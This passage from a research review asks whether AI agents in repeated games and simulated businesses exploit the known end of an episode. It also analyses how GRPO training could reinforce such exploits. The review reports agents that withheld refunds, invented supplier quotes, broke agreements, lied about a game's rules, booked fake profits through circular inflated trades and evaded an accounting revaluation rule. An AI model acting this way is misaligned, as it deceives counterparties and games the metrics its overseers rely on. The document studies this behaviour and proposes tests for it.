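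Gemini 3 Pro's result doesn't have this ambiguity, because it cooperated with nobody in the last round. Affonso compares this pattern with the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues describe. But a player could produce the same pattern without trying to influence what the other player believes, because it is also the best reply to a script that returns cooperation for cooperation.

The samples are small because each frontier model played each combination of game and script only once. Affonso gives two incompatible counts of the games used for each model's results, as few as 7 in one place and 56 to 90 in another. The percentages fit the larger counts, since 41 cooperative choices in 72 games make 56.9 per cent. On that basis, the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 in round 10 is about 11 points either way, and wider if we allow for the same scripts appearing in many games. The difference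 from Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated in none of its 61 last rounds, is far too large to be due to chance.

The results also combine ten games. One is the El Farol bar game, in which players decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than 60 per cent of them go. Staying at home can be the selfish choice there, so a "cooperative" last move in the combined figures isn't always generous.

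### Smaller and older models

Small models seem to take no account of the last round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models played a public goods game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the group gains 0.6. Someone who usually contributes ten tokens could therefore gain six by keeping them in the last round, when nobody can respond.

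People in a comparable experiment in St. Gallen reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round on average. Teo found that the models' average contributions instead rose slightly at every model size. The 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount even when the prompt identified the last round, at all but one setting of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Teo treats the exception as noise.

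The same model did give 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt stated a chance of continuing instead of a fixed length. When asked what it would give for various average contributions by the other players, it also matched them about as closely as people do.

Teo explains this combination with level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps they reason ahead. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. In Teo's explanation, a model retrieves from its training a level that suits the type of game, then keeps to it for all ten rounds. The behaviour fits this explanation, but it would look the same if the round number had no effect on the model's choices. Teo's paper is a working draft on one family of models, the largest of which is small compared with the models in Affonso's frontier group.

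Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, report that cooperation collapsed in the final rounds of another public goods game. Three copies of the same model played ten rounds, knowing the number in advance, and each chose every round whether to contribute 10 points or keep them. The study tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation began at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and fell over the whole game, faster in Vietnamese. By the end, all three players were usually keeping their points.

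This is weak evidence of an end effect. Players who respond to each other's free-riding will also contribute less and less in a game without a known end. A separate drop near round 10 would show that the last round matters, but Huynh and colleagues give no figure for that round. They also averaged only 6 to 10 runs per model, and some of those runs included an instruction to be selfish, which by itself brought cooperation close to zero.

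### The shared store

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) report that agents took sharply more from a shared store in the last period of a game. They ran 540 agents in groups of four, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova Pro. The store started with 200 units of material and could hold 300. In each of eight periods, every agent requested between 0 and 36 units. The store then refilled by a fifth of the missing amount if the group had taken less than half the stock, and by a tenth otherwise.

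In one version, the prompt explained only what the material was for. It went to the agent's region for that period and didn't carry over, so the amount an agent took didn't affect its later position. In another version, each agent had a reserve that started at 50 units. Whatever the agent took went into the reserve, upkeep used 20 units each period, and an agent whose reserve reached zero left the game for good. To last all eight periods, an agent had to take an average of at least 13.75 units a period. A third version did not explain what happened to the material.

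When payoffs were only stated, Claude agents took 17.7 units more in the last period than their mid-game average, more than doubling their usual withdrawal of about 15. Llama agents took 9.2 more. When agents had a reserve to maintain, the increases were 6.0 for Claude and 0.6 for Llama, and Llama's was too small to distinguish from zero. Downes and colleagues give no last-period figure for Nova, but its withdrawals rose gradually when it had a reserve and fell when it did not.

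Downes and colleagues conclude that Claude follows a cooperative script while the description gives it a reason to, and drops the script when the end of the game removes that reason. They think the reserve restrained the agents because it still mattered in the last period. But the reserve only penalized taking too little. An agent that took the full 36 units in period 8 would have been safer, so the need to stay solvent doesn't explain why the agents held back.

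Something else in the reserve version may have restrained them. It added several things at once, including the arithmetic of staying solvent, a running balance, feedback on that balance and the threat of removal. The averages also cover different sets of agents. By period 8, 22 per cent of the Claude agents and 25 per cent of the Llama agents with a reserve had run out and left, so only the remaining agents could take anything in the last period.

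Downes and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They tried only one temperature and one wording of the prompt. The last-period comparison was not among the main hypotheses they fixed before the full run, and they call it exploratory. They calculated standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each average, as if all agents were independent, but members of a group influenced one another, so the true uncertainty is greater. For Claude with stated payoffs, the standard error is 1.1 units, and it would have to be many times larger for chance to explain the rise of 17.7. The Llama rise of 9.2, with a standard error of 1.6, is also probably real.

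The most serious weakness is that the game has no real conflict of interest. Agents always received what they asked for, even when the store didn't hold enough. The store could never stay empty, because a tenth of 300 flowed back in, and the amount in it affected nobody's payoff, so one agent's greed couldn't hurt another. The agents had read a description of a shared resource that people could exhaust. The spike shows how they respond to such a description near the end, not that they cheat each other. The store had no use after period 8, so emptying it was closer to winding down than to betrayal.

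The same experiment shows how easily a general questionnaire can miss late behaviour. After the last period, each surviving agent stated how much it would take at each of ten levels of withdrawal by the others. When payoffs were only stated, 92 per cent of the Claude agents said they would take less when others took more, which Downes and colleagues class as cooperative. No agent of any model answered like a free rider, compared with about 30 per cent of people in a related game. Shortly before, those Claude agents had more than doubled their own withdrawals, but the questionnaire didn't ask what they would do in a last period.

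### Do cooperative models choose to cooperate at the end?

Affonso suggests that the Claude models cooperate in the last round because they value cooperation for its own sake, citing their written reasoning, which mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. Affonso also concedes that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

Defecting in the last round takes little backward induction, though. A player only has to notice that no round follows and that 5 points are more than 3. A model that cooperates there either fails to account for these facts or accounts for them and cooperates anyway.

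Failure to recognize the last round is the more likely explanation for Teo's small models. They generally didn't cut their contributions in the last round, and those below 32 billion parameters gave about the same whether or not the game had a fixed length. This explanation is less likely for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It cooperated exactly as often in round 10 as in round 9 of Affonso's games, but it changed its behaviour drastically in the last period of the store experiment, so it can evidently recognize a last period and act on it.

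The store result is also evidence against the idea that the model is simply disposed to cooperate to the end. The model may treat a partner who has just cooperated differently from a store that nobody will need again, which would fit both experiments. If it defected in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating partner would lose 3 points. In the store game, little in the description suggested that anyone would miss the material. This explanation is a guess from two experiments with different prompts. An experimenter could test it by telling some agents that another group will inherit the store after period 8.

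Whatever the disposition is, it depends on the partner and on the version of the model. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated after a defection, so it reciprocates cooperation but doesn't cooperate with everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell 29 points in the last round, while its successor's didn't fall at all. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) shows how much one sentence in the prompt can change a model's behavior. In ten-round games, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a player that had defected once. When told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. When told that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer ones might also exploit a partner more readily once they know that it won't retaliate.

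Better evidence would come from asking a model, just before its last move, how many rounds remain and which option would earn it more. If it answers both questions correctly and still cooperates, oversight can't explain its cooperation. Some games should omit the questions, because asking them might change the model's choice. Affonso's collection of 545,691 written explanations could also help, but so far Affonso has mainly counted words in them. The counts show, for instance, that Gemini 3 models write about trust until round 9 and about defecting in round 10, but they can't show whether a cooperative model had noticed that the game was about to end.

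### From ten rounds to a year of trading

These games make the opportunity at the end unusually easy to see. Affonso's prompt gave the round number and the total number of rounds, listed the payoffs, and offered the harmful action as one of two letters to choose from. An agent running a simulated shop for a year has to keep track of the date through hundreds of emails and orders and think of the exploit itself. A model that defects reliably in round 10 might never realize that it could leave a supplier unpaid.

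The neutral letters may also remove some of the model's reasons for restraint, because choosing F over J isn't recognizably wrong in the way that keeping a customer's refund is. On the other hand, an agent in a business simulation usually has instructions to finish with as much money as possible. Affonso used no system prompt (the standing instructions that set out a model's role) and planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale. So the rates in the table could be too high or too low for a model told to maximize its bank balance.

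A matrix game also has one last move, which both players make at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection in round 10 is visible at once. In a business, the last chance to cheat comes on a different day for each counterparty, and cheating can be harder to identify. If a supplier gives 30 days' credit and sends an invoice on day 340 of a 365-day episode, the bill is due on day 370. An agent that hasn't paid it when it is scored on day 365 has broken no promise, and its behaviour looks the same whether or not it meant to pay.

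The gains differ in size too. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in the last round raises a player's total by about 7 per cent, from 30 to 32. In the example of the $400 invoices, skipping the last one raised the year's profit by 15 per cent, and an agent that could do this to several suppliers at once would gain more. A model that gives up 2 points to be fair might not give up several hundred dollars when money is its only score.

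Finally, the people had more practice than the models. Selten and Stoecker's players had up to 25 games to learn how opponents behave near the end. Affonso's models began each game with no memory of other games, so their results are best compared with a person's first game, before experience leads people to start defecting earlier.

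## What do agents do in the last days of a simulated business?

In the last days of a simulated business, agents stop restocking, sell what they have and cut spending that can't pay off in time. Some agents also lie to suppliers, withhold refunds and inflate their accounts, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they do this more often as the end approaches. Among the trades with known dates, the most blatant took place in the first eight days of a 30-day run.

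### Emptying the shelves

The clearest case of wind-down comes from CEO Arena, where eight firms compete for 500 simulated days. Each firm has a reorder target for each product, and the simulator buys enough stock every day to meet it. The agent can change the targets once a week. If it leaves them unchanged, the firm keeps buying until the last day.

On day 490 of one run, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set all its reorder targets to zero. Yan and colleagues report that it bought no stock over days 491 to 500, took in $39,775 and spent $5,840. It had started the run with 1,200 units and finished with 53, worth $817 at liquidation prices.

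The timing was about right. The cheapest product costs $26, has an initial price of $40 and counts for $8 if it is left over. Buying one more unit gains $14 if it sells in time and loses $18 if it doesn't, so the agent should buy only if the chance of a sale is above 56 per cent. A unit ordered on day 491 would arrive around day 496. The most expensive product takes ten days to arrive, so one ordered that day would come too late to sell.

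Stopping these orders wronged nobody, because customers in CEO Arena pay only when the firm delivers, and contracts with business customers set a delivery deadline of day 500 or earlier and a penalty for missing it. A late cut in customer support would be harder to judge, and it's unclear from the accounts for those ten days whether the agent made one. Fixed overhead took at least $4,000 of the $5,840, which leaves at most $184 a day for support, advertising, storage and everything else.

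Yan and colleagues chose this run as an illustration after seeing the results. Its score was near the middle of the agent's 24 runs, but the averages over all 24 are better evidence. In the table, the score is the firm's gain over its starting value, and the fixed rule is a simple policy that uses no language model.

| Agent | Mean score | Mean value of leftover stock | Mean score without that stock | Firms that went bankrupt |
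|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 | $1,090 | $115,850 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 | $1,364 | $97,080 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 | $2,630 | $5,410 | 0% |
| Fixed rule | −$47,300 | $4,000 | −$51,300 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | $9,700 | −$124,210 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | $5,030 | −$124,810 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | $5,420 | −$164,750 | 12.5% |
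| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | $15,860 | −$330,220 | 12.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | $12,020 | −$446,900 | 37.5% |

The fixed rule is a useful comparison because it ignores the time remaining. Its $4,000 equals the liquidation value of its normal stock. Astra ended with stock worth about a quarter of that and Sol about a third, although both attracted more orders than the fixed rule did in the same position. If their leftover goods were the same mix as in the run above, Astra averaged about 70 units and Sol about 90.

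Some of this may be thrift rather than wind-down. Astra kept its stock low all year. In one run it cut its reorder targets on day 7, and in another it cut the target for the most expensive product from 400 units to 80 on day 147. Only the cut to zero on day 490 clearly depends on the end date. The weaker models' large leftover stocks are also ambiguous, because a bankrupt firm keeps its stock but can't sell it. One Doubao firm failed on day 110 with goods worth $151,610, and those goods account for more than half of that model's average leftover stock.

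Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed horizon creates "a genuine incentive to avoid late investments". The agents' private notes show that the stronger models accounted for it. Astra repeatedly compared its stock and capacity with demand and the time remaining. On day 231 of one run, Sol wrote, "Don't keep unused capacity just for terminal value", and moved to a smaller facility. Because the prompt tells agents to weigh the time remaining, these notes are better evidence of competence than of an inclination to exploit the end.

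Yan and colleagues removed the value of leftover goods from all 216 results to check whether it affected the ranking, and every agent kept its rank. But they recalculated the scores without rerunning the agents, which might have sold their last units at a deeper discount if only cash had counted. The recalculated scores also still include cash from late sales, so the check doesn't remove the benefit of winding down.

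### Customers with one payment left

CEO-Bench simulates a software company for 500 days. On day 469 of its best run, Claude Fable 5 had about $12.59 million in cash and 7,061 subscribers, each of whom paid every 30 days. To plan its last month, it wrote a script that forecast its cash under several assumptions about how many customers would renew. Chen and colleagues reproduce the script, which includes planned spending for each week. Operations spending pays for customer support and keeps the service running. The model tier is the quality of the AI model inside the product, and a higher tier costs more to run.

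| Days | Customers yet to pay in this billing cycle, at the start of the week | Due to pay that week | Planned operations spending | Planned model tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470–476 | 7,061 | 2,067 | $35,000 | 5 |
| 477–483 | 4,994 | 1,607 | $28,000 | 5 |
| 484–490 | 3,387 | 325 | $28,000 | 4 |
| 491–497 | 3,062 | 2,300 | $14,000 | 5 |
| 498–504 | 762 | 762 | $7,000 | 5 |

Planned operations spending falls by 80 per cent over the five weeks. In the script's central case, where 85 per cent of customers due to pay renew, the number of customers would fall by only about a fifth. Spending is much more closely tied to the number of customers who still have a payment due than to the number who use the service. For most customers with a payment due, it is the last one the company can collect before the run ends. A customer who pays on day 485 for another 30 days would get less support for the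 rest of the month.

This comes closer than anything else in these simulations to letting a relationship deteriorate because the episode is about to end, but it is weak evidence because the script is a forecast and doesn't record what the agent did. The run ended with $12.63 million, close to the central forecast of $12.60 million, but the company could have departed from its planned operations spending without much effect on that balance. The planned spending totals only $112,000, and holding it at $35,000 a week would have cost another $63,000, or half a per cent of the final cash.

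Using the lower model tier in the third week may have little to do with the episode ending, although it looks worse. The script assumes that only 8 per cent of the 325 customers due to pay that week would renew at the lower quality. By its figures, the company would lose roughly $39,000 in payments but save about $134,000 in computing costs across all its customers. Using the lower tier could be profitable whenever few bills fall due. At the higher tier, these customers pay about $160 for 30 days of service that costs about $150 to provide, so the company loses little future profit when they leave.

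GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ended with $11.3 million and no customers. Its customer base grew faster than those of the other leading agents, then shrank to zero by day 420. Chen and colleagues describe this as a gradual winding down, but an ideal plan would have kept customers longer, because a customer worth serving on day 420 could have paid at least two more times before day 500. Customer counts don't show whether Sol chose to let its customers go or lost them as competitors raised their expectations. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers around the middle of its best run and ended with $2.4 million. Fable 5 kept customers into the final week and earned more than either.

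All three are the best of three runs, and Sol's other two went bankrupt around day 190, so none of these trajectories is typical.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days to see whether agents behave differently when told to maximize cash over a shorter period. No model finished above its starting balance. This comparison could have been a good test of end effects, but the reported results cover cash rather than how the agents behaved. If a model cut support on day 40 of a 50-day run but not on day 40 of a 500-day run, the end date would be the obvious explanation.

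### Refunds, quotes and promises

In the vending-machine simulations, an agent emails suppliers and customers, which gives it more ways to wrong them. The conduct Andon Labs has reported in three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5) includes withheld refunds, invented quotes from rival suppliers, false claims of loyalty and 11 broken agreements. Sugiura and colleagues also cite reports by Andon Labs and Anthropic of agents colluding on prices and misleading suppliers in business simulations.

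These reports draw on two games. Fable 5's average of about $5,700 comes from Vending-Bench 2, where the simulator controls everyone the agent deals with. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and sell to the same customers, so they can also collude with or cheat each other. Citing a score from one game alongside a lie from the other would wrongly suggest that the lie earned the money.

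Whether any of this conduct is end-of-horizon exploitation depends on when it happened, and the end date affects each kind differently. An invented quote that wins a $10 discount on every order is worth $500 with 50 orders to go and $20 with two to go, so an agent that lies for profit has more reason to lie about prices early in the year. A false claim of loyalty is also worth more early if it wins a lasting discount, although the supplier then has more time to find out.

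Withheld refunds and broken agreements put future dealings at risk, and those dealings are worth less as the end approaches. If agents respond to the end date, both should become more common late in the year, while invented quotes should not. An agent that breaks agreements all year could also reach a total of 11, so a total without dates isn't evidence of an end effect.

The cash balance can't answer the question either. Chen and colleagues describe Fable 5's average balance in Vending-Bench 2 as growing steadily after some early volatility, but a few withheld refunds wouldn't be visible in a balance of several thousand dollars.

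### Inflated accounts

CoffeeBench provides dates for some misconduct, but Sugiura and colleagues observed none in its ordinary 90-day runs. No evaluated agent traded with the rival roaster or messaged it. The agents knew when the run would end, so a known end by itself wasn't enough to make them collude. The result is weaker evidence about default, which gains an agent nothing under CoffeeBench's scoring.

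Sugiura and colleagues then put both roasters under pressure in 30-day runs by setting a target of either $20,000 in revenue or $8,000 in net income, more than any model had reached without a target. The revenue prompt included a threat, modelled on earlier prompts by Andon Labs: "Hit it, you keep the role. Miss it, you are replaced." Under this prompt, the agent can keep its role after the scoring date, but only the target decides whether it does, so it still has no reason to leave the company in good condition.

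GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster in every test, and the model running the other varied. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which the two roasters sold each other goods at an inflated price, which Sugiura and colleagues defined as more than 1.5 times the most consumers would pay. Revaluation means the simulator writes down overpriced stock when it closes the books.

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target, no revaluation | Net-income target, with revaluation |
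|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one run with a revenue target, two Astra agents sold each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each firm recorded $30,000 in revenue. They did this on day 0, the first day of the run, so this isn't a case of agents behaving well until the end approaches.

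The trade still made use of the end date, because payment was due after 90 days, two months after the run would finish. The firms began with only $7,000 each, so neither could have paid a $30,000 bill from its own cash. In a longer run the two debts could cancel out, but each firm would have to trust the other to settle. An agent can therefore exploit the end date as early as the first day by agreeing to payments that fall due after the run is over.

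The net-income scheme was similar. On day 4 of another run, one Astra agent proposed that each firm sell the other a kilogram of coffee for $12,000 around day 26, and pointed out that no payment would fall due before the run ended. The other agent agreed, and they moved the trade to day 7. Each firm booked a profit of almost $12,000 on green coffee that had cost about $7. Each also recorded the kilogram it received as $12,000 of inventory, which would become an expense only when the firm sold the coffee, roasted it or let it expire. Green beans keep for 60 days, so they would not expire until after the run.

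The agents then had to avoid using the coffee. On days 14 and 15, one of them turned down orders from both retailers to protect its false profit until the accounts closed, because roasting would have used up the expensive kilogram first.

With revaluation, the simulator would write down the kilogram priced at $12,000 at the end, and inflated trades fell from 6 of 12 runs to 1 of 12. The two Astra agents looked for a way around this too. The simulator values roasted coffee at the median price retailers paid in the last 14 days, up to a fixed ceiling, and uses the ceiling if there were no such sales. The agents stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers before the end of the run and sold it to each other at the highest price the valuation would accept. Each sale produced a profit, and the simulator did not write down the coffee's value.

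The inflated trades are the clearest case in these simulations of manipulation that had to happen late, because only the last 14 days of sales affected the valuation. They were also a response to a particular accounting rule and a demanding target, and the same model ran both roasters. When Sonnet 5.5 ran the other roaster, it refused Astra's proposal of an inflated trade on the first day, although it had the same revenue target. In further tests, the inflated trades stopped when one sentence was added to the prompt, either warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud. The agents then tried legitimate methods, such as selling below cost.

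### How to tell late misconduct from steady misconduct

The simplest test is to plot breaches against the number of days remaining. A breach here means refusing to pay a valid refund, leaving a due bill unpaid, breaking an agreement or making a false statement to a counterparty. The plot should show the share of opportunities that led to a breach, not just the number of breaches. Suppose an agent refuses one refund in five all year, but its business grows and refund requests rise from 5 in the first month to 20 in the last. Refusals will rise from one to four even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

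A handful of breaches isn't enough to show that agents cheat more near the end. If 11 breaches fell at random over a 365-day year, about one would fall in the last 30 days on average. Three or more would fall in that period about one time in 18, and four or more about one time in 100. These figures assume that opportunities are spread evenly and that one breach doesn't lead to another. The second assumption probably fails if an agent adopts cheating as a policy. A convincing study would need many runs and should treat each run, not each breach, as the independent unit.

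The plot should also record when the cost of each breach would fall due. If it used only the trade date, the coffee trade on day 0 would look like early misconduct. A second plot would reveal this timing by showing how many bills the agent arranged to fall due just before and just after the end.

Even a clear rise in broken promises near the end of a run could have a cause other than the approaching end. When all runs are the same length, an agent on day 350 has always been running for a long time and always has little time left. It might break more promises by then because its notes have become cluttered or because it has learned that suppliers don't retaliate. Doing more runs of the same length won't separate these explanations.

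Experimenters could separate them by running copies of the same business that differ only in the stated end date. They would save the simulation on day 340, including its cash, stock, emails and the agent's notes, and start many copies from that point. They would tell some agents that the run ends on day 365 and others that it ends on day 730. Every agent should get an announcement, even if its end date hasn't changed, so that the announcement itself can't explain any difference in behavior. The experimenters would also have to correct any mention of the old date in the agent's notes.

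Each copy should give the agent a chance to cheat, such as by refusing a valid refund request or leaving an overdue bill unpaid when it can afford to pay. It should also include an ordinary business decision, such as whether to restock a slow-selling item. If agents with 25 days left buy less stock than agents with more time but pay as many refunds, they have noticed the end date and aren't using it to cheat. If they change neither, they may not have noticed the date, so their honesty is weak evidence that they wouldn't exploit it. If agents with less time left refuse more of the payments they owe, that would be direct evidence that the end date causes misconduct.

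The number of copies matters because the same agent can act differently each time it starts from the same point. In three sets of CEO Arena runs with the same random seed, Sol's average scores were $87,210, $17,000 and $66,980. An experimenter would need about 200 independent decisions for each end date to have a good chance of detecting an increase in refusals from 10 to 20 per cent. Each copy only has to run until the agent makes its decision, not to the end of the year, which keeps the expense down.

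A third test is to extend the run without warning. The agent acts until day 365 believing the business will close, then learns it will stay open for another 60 days. Unlike a run-off period, an extension gives the agent control again. It would reveal damage that the original score left out, such as empty shelves, customers who don't come back and suppliers who refuse to deliver. In the Astra run described earlier, the firm had cheated nobody, but it had only 53 units left, had been taking in almost $4,000 a day, and would have needed at least five days to get new stock. Its shelves would probably have been bare for most of a week.

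The extension is less useful for judging intentions, because learning of it changes the agent's incentives. Suppliers that no longer mattered to the agent on day 365 become valuable again once the business continues. Suppose the agent left an overdue $500 bill unpaid on day 365, when it had the money, and paid it the next morning. It may have withheld payment because of the end date, or it may simply pay late. The experimenter could distinguish the two by running other copies of the agent that know from the start that the business will continue, and checking whether they pay the same bill on time.

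## Does training on such episodes teach agents to exploit the end?

Training on such episodes should teach an agent to exploit the end if the agent can tell that the end is near, sometimes tries the exploit, and deals with counterparties that can't respond before the run is over. Researchers have seen simulated robots learn last-moment moves under these conditions. No published study appears to have measured what language models trained on simulated businesses do in the last week of a run.

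### One training update

Suppose a language model plays the same simulated year eight times, and its last bill from a supplier is for $400. In six runs it pays every bill and ends with $1,000. In the other two it skips the last one and ends with $1,400. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, compares each run with the others in its group. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, used it to train agents in a simulated supply chain. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their formula for a run's advantage is

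A = (R − m) / s

where R is the run's reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation.

Here the mean is $1,100. Six runs are $100 below it and two are $300 above it, so the variance is (6 × 100² + 2 × 300²) / 8 = 30,000 and the standard deviation is about $173. Each paying run gets an advantage of −100/173, or about −0.58, and each defaulting run gets 300/173, or about +1.73. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make its output in the defaulting runs more likely and its output in the paying runs less likely.

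Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gain. If skipping the bill had earned only $1, and the runs had otherwise ended with the same balance, the advantages would have been the same. They depend only on how many of the eight runs default:

| Runs that default | Advantage of a defaulting run | Advantage of a paying run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
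| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training reinforces a default most strongly when the other seven runs in the group pay. Once all eight runs default, the comparison no longer favours either choice, so the reward does not move the model back towards paying.

Real runs also differ through luck, which weakens the signal. If luck alone gave final balances a standard deviation of $2,000, skipping the bill would raise a run's advantage by about 0.2 on average, compared with 2.3 in the example, and the algorithm would need many more runs to detect the difference. Trainers try to reduce this noise. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) train small language models to trade and set prices. They give all eight runs in a group the same random draws, so differences in reward come mostly from the model's actions. This helps the model learn small improvements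 in its trading, and it would help it learn a small exploit just as well.

### What else the update reinforces

When each run gets a single reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in that run gets the same advantage. If a defaulting run contains 200,000 tokens and the decision not to pay takes up 200 of them, an update that makes those 200 more likely also makes the other 199,800 more likely, including those in a stock order from March and a polite email from June.

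Long and colleagues also tried crediting each decision only with the costs from its own week onward, which worked better in their supply chain. It wouldn't help here, because when the only reward comes at the end, the total from any week onward is the same final balance. Even with weekly rewards, a gain in the last week counts towards the total for every earlier week, so all the decisions before the default share the credit for it.

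Most of this misplaced credit should average out. Suppose the model thanks the supplier warmly in four of the eight runs, and one of those four defaults. The pushes on that habit are +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which add up to zero apart from rounding. In another group the habit may by chance appear in both defaulting runs, but over many groups a habit unrelated to the score gets no consistent push.

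Behavior that tends to accompany defaulting doesn't average out across groups. The model might write in its notes on day 340 that bills due after day 365 won't count, or order more goods on credit in the last month. These actions would appear mostly in high-scoring runs, so the algorithm would repeatedly reinforce them. It would also make the model less likely to produce what appears in the runs where it paid, including any reasoning that the supplier delivered in good faith and should get its money. The update could therefore change how the model thinks about debts as well as whether it pays the last one.

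### Knowing how much time is left

An agent can time a default only if it has some idea of how much of the episode remains. In the classic experiments on this, Pardo and colleagues (2017) trained agents with and without a countdown. They used proximal policy optimisation, an older relative of GRPO that learns to predict future rewards. The countdown was an extra input, a number scaled to between −1 and 1.

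On 19 standard control tasks, most of them 1,000 steps long, the countdown often raised scores and made training more stable. Without it, the feedback is confusing because two situations that look identical to the agent can lead to very different rewards if one has 500 steps left and the other has five. In a pole-balancing task, the agent with a countdown quickly learned that its remaining reward shrinks as time runs out, while the agent without one slowly learned a single average value.

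The countdown also changed what agents did at the end. In a small grid world, an agent lost 1 point for each move and earned 20 or 50 for reaching a goal, and the episode lasted three steps. When no goal was within reach, an agent given the remaining time stayed where it was, while one without that information moved anyway. Staying put is the grid-world equivalent of wind-down, since the agent avoids losing points that it has no time to earn back.

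The one-legged robot's final dive, described earlier, also depended on the countdown. In 300-step episodes, the robot without a countdown didn't learn to dive. The dive would generally have led to a fall, so training can teach a last-moment move that would be ruinous in a longer episode. But the dive harmed only the robot, so it isn't evidence that training teaches agents to cheat others.

An agent may be able to tell how much time is left even without a countdown. Pardo and colleagues note that when every episode has the same length, elapsed time is as informative as remaining time, and the agent can measure it. Other observations can also reveal the time, such as how far a robot has travelled. In a simulated shop, an agent that always trains on 365-day years could learn from its rewards alone that bills left unpaid around day 360 never cause trouble.

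### Trying the exploit

GRPO can reinforce skipping the last bill only if the model skips it in some run. If that happens in one run in 1,000, less than 1 per cent of groups of eight runs will include an example. If it happens in one run in 100, about 8 per cent will. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro already defected in every last round, so a model like that might skip the bill from the start of training if it treated a supplier as it treats an opponent in a game.

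Tran and Yu found that this condition can completely prevent models from learning a profitable strategy. They trained models, chiefly Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices for one of two competing firms in episodes of 16 periods. When the rival was a script that kept undercutting, a costly price war would have deterred it and paid for itself. But the models rarely tried price wars and didn't learn the strategy in any run. They learned to match the rival's cuts instead. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training runs, the models learned to use them.

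Complicated exploits should therefore be harder to learn than simple ones. The circular coffee trades in CoffeeBench required two firms to agree on an absurd price and a payment date after the end of the run, which an agent is unlikely to do by accident. Leaving a bill unpaid requires no action. An agent that forgets a $400 bill in the last week gets the same advantage as one that planned to keep the money, so training can reinforce an exploit that began as an oversight. After enough updates, the model may regularly leave such bills unpaid without ever having reasoned that it could get away with it.

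### Facing a counterparty that can't respond

What an agent learns also depends on how the other players react. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a ten-round bargaining game. In each round, two players bargain over ten coins. Each player is privately dealt a rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Their combined score is highest when they are honest about their hands and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins.

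Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and after about 50 training steps the small model began to exploit its opponent. In some conversations it lied about the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to use little reasoning, accepted this. The reward measured only points, and the small model earned more of them by lying to this opponent.

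The result changed when the opponent punished greed during the game and then returned to cooperation. A model trained against that opponent learned to cooperate, because it couldn't earn more by cheating.

It can't do so in the last round, though, so the most profitable plan may still be to cooperate for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth. Piche and colleagues report rewards averaged over all the rounds. A single late betrayal would barely change that average, so we can't tell from it whether their agents learned to cheat at the end or to cooperate throughout.

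### Does betrayal come earlier with experience?

People who play many ten-round games gradually start defecting earlier. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same trend in language models. They grouped five copies of a model and had every pair play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the number of rounds stated in the prompt. The agents then played more episodes, in which they could see an anonymous record of the earlier ones. Jung and colleagues recorded the round in which each agent first defected, or 11 if it never did. If the models learned from experience as people do, this number would fall from one episode to the next.

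The five open models tested, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, didn't cleanly follow the human pattern of steady cooperation followed by defection. They sometimes defected early for no clear reason, or switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so the first defection often didn't mark the end of cooperation.

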